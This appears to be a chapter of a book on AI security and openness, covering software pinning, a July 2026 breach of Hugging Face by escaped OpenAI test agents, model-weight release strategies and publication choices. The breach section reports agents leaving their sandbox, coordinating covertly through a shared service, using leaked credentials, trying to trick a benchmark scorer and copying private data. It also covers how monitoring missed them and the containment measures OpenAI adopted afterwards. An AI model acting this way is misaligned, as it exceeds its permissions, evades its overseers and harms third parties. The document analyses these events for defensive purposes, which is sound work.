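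Pinned software gets old, and AI software changes especially fast. Between the two attacks on it, LiteLLM went from version 1.82 to 1.107, about one minor version every eight days. In September, a fault in version 1.100.0 used up a customer's computer memory and caused outages. A fix was ready for the next version two days before 1.100.0 became the stable release, but customers who stayed on 1.100 had to wait for it until September 9. Upgrading promptly can also be costly. In July, two new versions broke a cost-saving feature for some customers of Amazon's AI service, and daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams that reported the problem.

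A cooldown is a compromise between the two. The user tells the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, which gives others time to find malware. PyPI blocked or froze the malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours in both attacks, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, make one by default. Cooldowns depend on someone else looking at the new version first. Users sent all 13 reports that PyPI received about LiteLLM in March. If everyone waited three days, security researchers would have to find such malware by themselves.

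OpenAI was introducing a cooldown when the TanStack attack reached it, but two employees' computers had not yet received the new settings, according to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The malware stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them and told all users of its Mac apps to update by June 12.

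Having fewer dependencies avoids some of these choices. The campaign that hit TanStack also put a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package on PyPI. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package.

Publishing a fix also makes users who have pinned an older version easier to attack, because anyone can compare the fixed version with the one before it and work out the flaw. LiteLLM now gives the fixes for its most severe flaws to users of a private download site before it publishes them. This gives those users time to upgrade, but everyone else unknowingly runs the flawed version for longer. An experiment on an isolated computer can reasonably stay pinned for years after the paper comes out, since hardly anyone can reach the computer, but a public demo built from the same code needs someone to keep upgrading it.

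## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and during the test the agents got out of their isolated environment and reached Hugging Face over the internet, though nobody had told them to. Exposed credentials, shared services and the automatic handling of strangers' files, which usually cause trouble one at a time, all contributed to the break-in.

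The activity that Hugging Face later reconstructed ran from July 9 to July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in to the production systems that run the public site took place from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that they were its own. OpenAI published its report on August 26, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, published a separate one the same day.

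The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems. The only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test, according to Hugging Face's summary, which is reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or demos. Tampering would have been much worse than the copying, since a few changed models could have reached a large share of the hub's users.

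### A benchmark with public materials

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must find a flaw in a piece of software and exploit it. A successful exploit produces a short text called a flag. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

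Once online, some agents read the ExploitGym paper and its code on GitHub. The code made it easy to work out a flag without solving the task. But the paper explained that a flag alone was not enough, because the scoring also checked whether the model had exploited the intended flaw. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have more material about the benchmark and looked for it there.

According to METR and Redwood, the agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This corrects early accounts, which described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce a flag for any task. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the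 attack. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which did not check how a model had obtained the flag.

ExploitGym followed open-research practice by publishing its code, which other groups need to check the benchmark's scoring. But a model with internet access can read the same code during the test, and solutions kept in a private dataset are only as secure as the site that stores them. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, where other developers could have collected it for training.

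### What open sharing contributed

Hugging Face's servers open the datasets people upload so visitors can preview and search them without downloading anything. The agents uploaded malicious datasets, and the servers processed them like any others. Hugging Face had stopped its software library from running the scripts that came with datasets, but other parts of its processing software still had flaws that nobody had reported. The company has since fixed them.

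A hub can keep dataset previews and make them less dangerous by processing strangers' files on machines that hold no valuable credentials and can't reach the rest of its network. Users create thousands of repositories a day, which is too many to check by hand before processing. Turning off previews would be safer for the hub, but people would then have to download a dataset to see what was in it, which moves the risk to their own computers.

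The agents also needed accounts to upload from. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them with the others. The owners of the credentials had made the same mistake as the doctoral student with her notebook. Searches for leaked credentials normally measure how many are exposed, not whether anyone uses them, but in this case the agents did use them. The leak may have saved the agents time without being essential, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account.

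Other people's carelessness also helped the agents. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They also took over a benchmark application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. This gave them a base outside OpenAI, though Modal's own platform was not breached.

### What OpenAI's research setup contributed

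OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Agents got software packages from an internal service that kept copies of public ones, which is a sensible precaution against malicious packages. But many different experiments used the same service, and OpenAI had deliberately given them the same credential. Agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages by leaving files on the service, which the shared credential already allowed. The service could also reach the internet, and flaws in it gave the agents a way to reach it too.

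Sharing a credential saves a large company the same trouble it saves a university group. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new experiments on July 5 and 6, after an earlier incident, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt service. Separate credentials would have made it harder for the agents to cooperate, but evidently would not have been enough to stop them.

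OpenAI also protected its internal tests less than its products. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, which was reasonable because a model that refuses the tasks can't show how well it could do them. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without stopping the model. OpenAI already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

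The agents left many signs that such monitoring could have detected. For example, one agent's reasoning included the words "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

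Even without those monitors, OpenAI had several warnings. The following table is based on its two August 26 publications.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board's significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
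| July 4–5 | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | Staff took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

The responders on June 27 had already recognized that agents were using the service as a message board. That was eight days before the July 5 incident, but the information didn't reach the people in the company with the authority to act on it. A hacking test would also be expected to produce suspicious network activity, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

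IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes these missed signs. That seems right for the period after June 27. No company can fix unknown flaws like the ones the agents used, but stopping the run required only a decision.

### Hosted models that refused to help

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its security software uses language models to sort through alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the company had contained the attack and begun investigating before OpenAI made contact. The agents had scattered benchmark code across Hugging Face's systems, and staff could not always tell it from real malware. When in doubt, they rebuilt the machine, and they ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure.

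To find out what the agents had done, the staff analyzed about 17,600 recorded actions, which they grouped into some 6,280 clusters. They first tried leading commercial models hosted by their makers, but the requests included large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model helped staff rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and decode most of the agents' encrypted material. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

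The agents made some of this easier by leaving encryption keys behind. A more careful intruder would have been harder to trace with any model. Hugging Face also published no comparison between GLM-5.2 and other models on the same logs, and as the main host of open-weight models it has an interest in the result. Its account shows that an open-weight model was good enough for this job when the hosted models the company tried were unavailable for it.

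Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals by arranging access beforehand. Security teams can apply to use OpenAI's models for defense through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, but Hugging Face joined only after the breach. A company that hosts millions of strangers' files could have foreseen that it would eventually need to analyze an attack. On this view, the refusals resulted from poor preparation, and filters that stop most attackers are worth the inconvenience to unregistered defenders.

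Hugging Face's disclosure also recommends preparing in advance, but by choosing and testing a capable model that defenders can run themselves. Running its own model let the company avoid refusals and keep the attack data, including the credentials in it, on its own machines. Trusted access can't keep the data in-house, because the investigator still has to send it to the provider, which in this case might have been OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack. The disclosure adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

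A large company could make both preparations, but smaller ones may struggle with the second. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether an organization without expensive hardware could do anything similar, and another replied that four small desktop machines would run GLM-5.2 well enough. Even if that's true, someone has to set up the machines and practice with them before an attack.

### What outsiders could check

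Nearly everything known about the breach comes from the two companies involved. Hugging Face said it published code and evidence from its systems "because the technique matters more than the incident" (Constellation Research, *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release its details too, so that others could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). He requested complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing to build defenses, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

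Complete records would help defenders learn to recognize such attacks, but they would probably also contain methods that other attackers could copy. OpenAI chose a middle course and showed some of the records to a few outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the three researchers' six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, mostly from July 7 to 13. This access allowed them to correct the story about stolen answers, but because of the dates they could see little of what staff had decided in May and June. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

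The July 2026 breach showed that leaked research credentials are not too obscure for an intruder to use, and that a safety filter can hinder a defender. But a hub can't estimate from one case how often to expect such an attack, and the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had lowered the models' refusals, some agents had far more reasoning time than customers can buy, and the model that did most of the damage was a prototype not meant for release. When OpenAI repeated the benchmark with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some early experiments.

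A single case also cannot show which weakness mattered most, since they were all present together. To separate the causes, investigators would need many incidents, some with shared credentials and some without. The Decoder reports that Anthropic described similar escapes from test environments and that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. That would extend to accidents some of the openness that researchers already expect for experiments.

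### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service where its agents had been running code for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It soon restored a limited version, then examined each type of experiment before letting it resume. It also stopped all work with the prototype, encrypted its weights and restricted access to them.

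The lasting changes removed many of the conveniences that the agents had used. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent permissions. Untrusted code from a model must now run in a more strongly isolated environment. High-risk experiments are surrounded by two separate sets of network controls, so one flaw should no longer be enough to reach the internet. The only internet connection these experiments may have, direct or indirect, is to a controlled service that supplies stored pages for particular tasks. Other research can also use that service, but fetching live pages requires case-by-case approval.

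OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful models for investigation, and serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the experiment. On June 27, the default was to continue the run unless someone found a reason to stop it.

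OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity being watched, though this varies widely. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. The company describes the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

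OpenAI tightened its rules both because of the breach and because early tests had suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might be capable of especially dangerous hacking. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the resulting delay was due to each. Some of it came from making the changes late, since redesigning an environment is harder when hundreds of experiments already depend on it.

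The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to ignore instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. In the short term, OpenAI's own researchers had to queue to restart their experiments, because each type of experiment first had to move to the new environment. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

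## Releasing model weights: open, staged and gated

After the July breach, OpenAI could stop all work with the prototype that had done most of the damage and lock its weights away. A developer that has published its weights can't do this, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model. LAION had the same trouble recalling its image links.

### Why weights are harder to take back than software

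When maintainers find a flaw in a software package, they usually change a few lines and publish a new version. Users have a reason to install it, since the flaw puts their own computers at risk. What a model has learned is spread across billions of weights, so its developer has to train it further to fix a flaw, then publish a new file. The old file still works. If the flaw is that the model will help someone plan an attack, the danger is to other people, and a user who wants that help will keep the old version.

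A company that hosts a model handles every request, so it can notice that a customer is probing a power company's network and close that customer's account. It can also change the safeguards for all customers overnight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release weights, because people can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model on computers that nobody monitors.

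Developers can choose among several levels of access between keeping a model private and releasing it to everyone. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's study of how to release its GPT-2 model, described such a range in a 2023 paper. The table shows a simplified version.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Stop all use | OpenAI's prototype, July 2026 |
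| Hosted, for approved users | The developer | Choose users, check requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Hosted, for the public | The developer | Check requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Gated download | Approved users | Choose recipients, contact them, take legal action if they break the terms | LLaMA, February 2023 |
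| Open weights | Anyone | Publish a newer version | Qwen |

A company that hosts its model can offer it to different customers on different terms. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organizations it has vetted. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't make that distinction, since everyone gets the same file.

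### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Staged release means releasing a model gradually, with pauses to look for problems. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. In February it published a paper about the model and released the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November. In the meantime, outside researchers studied the risks. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda.

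The plan depended on nobody else building the full model first. In August, two graduate students at Brown University announced that they had replicated it using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the delay gave people time to prepare or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, but there is no way to tell which from this one case.

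Meta released LLaMA through a gated download in February 2023. Researchers applied for the weights, and those Meta approved received them under a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies but couldn't remove those that people had already saved.

Meta's control depended on every approved researcher keeping the file private, and on the security of every computer that held it. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, either deliberately or by being hacked. The chance that at least one copy escapes is 63%. Stricter vetting would lower each person's risk, but a release has to reach many people to be useful to science. Gating downloads can still let a developer know whom to contact about a problem, as with the cleaned LAION dataset,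 but it is a poor way to keep weights confidential. In July 2023 Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available to most businesses as well as researchers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help. On April 7, 2026, it announced that only selected organizations would get access, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. These organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

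A few outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, they belonged to a private online forum and used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that they guessed the model's online location using the pattern from Anthropic's earlier models and details from a data breach at Mercor. Mercor, an AI hiring company, had confirmed an incident linked to the malicious LiteLLM packages, so those packages may have helped the outsiders find the model.

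The group had been using Mythos Preview regularly for about two weeks, apparently not for hacking, when Bloomberg reported it. Anthropic found no sign that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems. It has since revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC.

Anthropic's control therefore depended on its contractors' security as well as its own. Jeff Brown, an adviser at IANS, blamed "a third-party contractor, predictable URL conventions, and shared credentials." These are ordinary weaknesses, much like those of a university group that shares one token. Predictable URLs would have mattered less if each contractor's credential had worked only for the models that contractor was meant to test.

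Anthropic could end the access because the group never had the weights, whereas Meta could do little about LLaMA once others had its weights. But revoking access can't take back what a model has already produced, so the group would have kept any working attacks it had obtained.

### How long a head start lasts

A restricted release also gains less time when competitors catch up quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues describe the two models as similarly strong at building complete attacks. Anthropic had moved ahead again by then. Baptista and Chen report that Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

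Other comparisons suggest a similar delay. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed models in this area, down from an earlier six to ten.

Z.ai also staged its release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners early access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find flaws and perhaps to write fixes, but many organizations take longer to install them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting registration requirements.

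### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, another Chinese company, changed what its model had learned before releasing the weights. The hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen steadily during training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the increase to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practiced during reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

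Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. In each test task, the model received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

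The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. An attacker who can try again or move on to another target would lose little.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from extending what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cuts also dropped K3.1 Pro below another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

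Moonshot's rule limits how much one release adds to what attackers can already get. But the limit rises whenever any company makes a stronger model public, so a developer could follow the rule and still release a very dangerous model a few months after its competitors. Outsiders would also have trouble enforcing the rule, because Moonshot measured compliance with its own internal test.

Removing material from the training data may be a more durable safeguard than teaching a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the skill, and people can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, as they did with the altered DeepSeek models on Hugging Face. Teaching a model a skill it never learned takes suitable data and more computing. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by November 4, which would let other researchers measure how much data and computing that model would need.

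The cuts also hinder defenders. Baptista and Chen note that turning a flaw into a working attack is a standard part of defensive research, because it shows which flaws need fixing first. Moonshot itself argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review.

### What open weights offer defenders

The hospital in the doctoral student's project could run an open-weight model on its own computers, so no patient letter would have to leave the building, but it would have to secure the model server itself. Hugging Face also kept the attack data on its own machines when it investigated the July breach with GLM-5.2. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorized security testing.

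Releasing weights also lets outsiders inspect a model. AISI says that some safety research requires the weights, including part of its own work on model transparency. Researchers who have them can record what happens inside a model as it answers, or change parts of it and observe the effects. With a hosted model, they usually see only the answers. A developer could provide much of this benefit without releasing the weights by letting selected researchers study them on a controlled computer, as secure research environments do with patient data. But the developer would then decide who gets access, which is a problem if the research might embarrass it.

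Open weights also protect users from losing access to a model when its supplier withdraws it. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after launching them because the US government had put export controls on both (Masnick and Gellis, 2026). A business running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost it this way. But the episode is also an argument for developers hosting their models instead of releasing the weights. The export controls followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and no order could have withdrawn a model that people had already downloaded.

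The benefit is smaller if everyone chooses the same open model, because thousands of organizations could then share one weakness even though each runs its own copy.

### Would someone steal closed weights anyway?

In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioned whether closing model weights would keep American models from China, as some people hoped. He wrote that foreign governments are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from able to prevent theft. He concluded that if models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would probably still have them, while universities and small businesses would go without.

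Theft by a few governments gives far fewer people access to model weights than publication does. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile state steals the weights, *S* the harm that state could do with them, and *O* the harm that everyone else could do. The expected harm is *p* × *S* if the developer keeps the weights closed and *S* + *O* if it publishes them, so publishing adds (1 − *p*) × *S* + *O*. If theft is certain, the first term is zero, and Zuckerberg is right that secrecy offers no protection from that state. The second term, *O*, remains however likely theft is. It includes harm from criminal gangs and lone attackers who could download published weights but could never break into a well-defended laboratory.

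A thief also has reasons to keep stolen weights secret, since sharing them would reveal the theft and help the thief's rivals. And the thief has to steal each new model separately, while open release makes every version available the day it comes out.

Stolen secrets sometimes reach the public, though. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A stolen model could be published in the same way, so the risk of theft includes some risk of the wider harm.

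The calculation leaves out the benefits of release, which Zuckerberg considered large. They may well outweigh *O* for most models. Where they do, the benefits justify release, and the likelihood of theft adds little to the case unless the main worry is a foreign state. Laboratories can also make theft less likely by protecting their weights better.

### The case for restraint

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on July 27, 2026, that the company does not support a ban on open-weight models. He calls models without dangerous abilities a public good. He is concerned about those that could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, because developers can't easily apply safeguards to open weights, monitor their use or withdraw them. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, since the people planning such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate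 American businesses.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. Test results would be used to judge whether a particular open model adds to the risk. He concedes that the system would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

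Two months later, Fasano and colleagues applied this concern to GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, although they acknowledged that defenders can use the model too.

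Better refusals would not have solved the problem that Fasano and colleagues describe. CAISI observed in its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts. Stronger refusals would mainly stop people who use the model through someone else's service or don't know how to remove the safeguards. Safeguards on hosted models fail too, as the June jailbreak showed, but the host can fix them for everyone.

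Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on free competitors. The bypass rates are still useful, because anyone with the weights can repeat the test. The claim that GLM-5.3 makes attackers significantly more capable needs further evidence about what they could already do with other models and how much skill they still need.

### The industry letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance

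Kimi K3's release in July set off the public dispute. The model came close to the best American ones, and reports followed that the US government might restrict Chinese models. On July 24, NVIDIA published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in which technology companies urged the government not to restrict open weights. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google did so soon afterward. The news site PPC Land counted 77 signatories by July 27. Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

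The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many systems in the US military. The comparison works well for reuse, since a startup can build on either without asking permission, but less well for security, because open-source projects depend on finding flaws, fixing the code and sending everyone the correction.

On July 27, NVIDIA and dozens of partners formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defense. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the breach of Hugging Face as proof that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. NVIDIA also wants critical industries to have several suppliers so that no single failure can disable them all.

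Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* lists contributions promised by alliance members, such as Hugging Face's safetensors format and methods from the computer maker HPE for verifying the identity of AI agents. NVIDIA is also contributing NOOA, a framework for testing and tracing agents, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). These tools would also be useful to a company that used only closed models, so they only weakly support the alliance's request that regulators treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities."

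Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, sees both moves as an effort to prevent a government crackdown. NVIDIA, which leads the alliance, also profits from openness through its chip sales. On the other side, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, charge that safety rules could protect the largest AI companies from competition. Since both sides have commercial motives, we can't tell which is right by looking at motives.

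### Lambert's reassessment

In early autumn, Lambert, who builds open models himself, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little sign that much had changed. On that view, predictions of severe harm from open models were on course to be wrong.

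A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October," followed. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected the software industry to go through an expensive change in how it works, and gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a disaster.

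Lambert also describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to lure people to the page, choose which files to take and avoid getting caught. This supports his view that a model's ability to find flaws doesn't lead directly to harm, though other AI tools could help with some of those steps.

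A month without visible disaster was weak evidence, since intruders often go unnoticed for longer than that. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, because defenders use the same models to search for flaws, and a jump in disclosures may mean that they are finding flaws before attackers do.

### Which disagreements are factual

Part of the dispute is about values. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), thinks the best reason to support open models is to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Someone who fears control by a few companies more than attacks by many individuals may favor release even if they accept all of Anthropic's measurements. People also disagree about whether developers should have to show that a model is safe before release or critics should have to show that it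 is dangerous.

Other disagreements are about facts. Amodei accepts much of the industry letter but disputes its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Which side benefits more probably depends on the field. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and send a fix to all its customers within days. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Researchers could test this claim for software by comparing how long defenders take to find and install fixes with how long attackers take to exploit the same flaws.

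Amodei also doubts that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. He points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which might make open models safer. One could test this directly by giving outside teams a fixed budget to restore the abilities a developer had removed. If that cost nearly as much as training the abilities from scratch, the developer could publish weights with much more confidence.

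The danger posed by current open models can also be measured, but the results go out of date quickly. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also failed to run code of its choosing in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this as a sign that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants. By October, though, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test, even after the cuts.

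The hardest of these questions to answer is whether published weights have already caused additional attacks. Investigators would have to find out which model an attacker used and whether a closed one would have sufficed, but someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

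## Deciding which research to publish

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still give away much of what makes the model good by publishing its training methods. Because nobody can take back a paper once people have read it, researchers have to judge before publishing who will use its contents and for what.

### What a paper gives away

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train models with half the usual computing power. This would be an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Rivals would gain the most from a paper about it, because they already have the computers to use it. University researchers could test the method and build on it. Attackers would gain little, unless cheaper training let them build a dangerous model they couldn't afford before.

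A paper about a vulnerability, such as a wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, is useful to attackers the day it comes out. It also helps the chatbot's maker if a fix exists, and it lets other companies check their own systems for the same flaw.

Papers about defenses are awkward to publish. A hospital can't judge a filter without knowing how it works and what it misses, but the same description helps attackers evade it. Graf and colleagues raised this problem with published data filters, which attackers can use to test text before planting it.

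Even routine details in a paper can help an intruder. In July, an intruder drew on the ExploitGym paper's description of its scoring, but without that description readers could not have judged what a high score meant.

### Why cryptographers publish their designs

Security by obscurity means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military codes, argued against it in 1883. He thought a system should stay secure even if the enemy stole its design.

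Modern encryption puts all the secrecy into a key, a long random number. Everyone can know the procedure for scrambling a message, but an attacker without the key still can't read it. The owner of a leaked key can replace it in a moment, whereas a leak of a secret procedure would put every user at risk until somebody invented another.

In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI researchers can learn from this history. They concede that hiding a design helps a little, because an attacker first has to work out what the system does. But they think relying on it creates a false sense of security and lets fewer outsiders check the design for mistakes.

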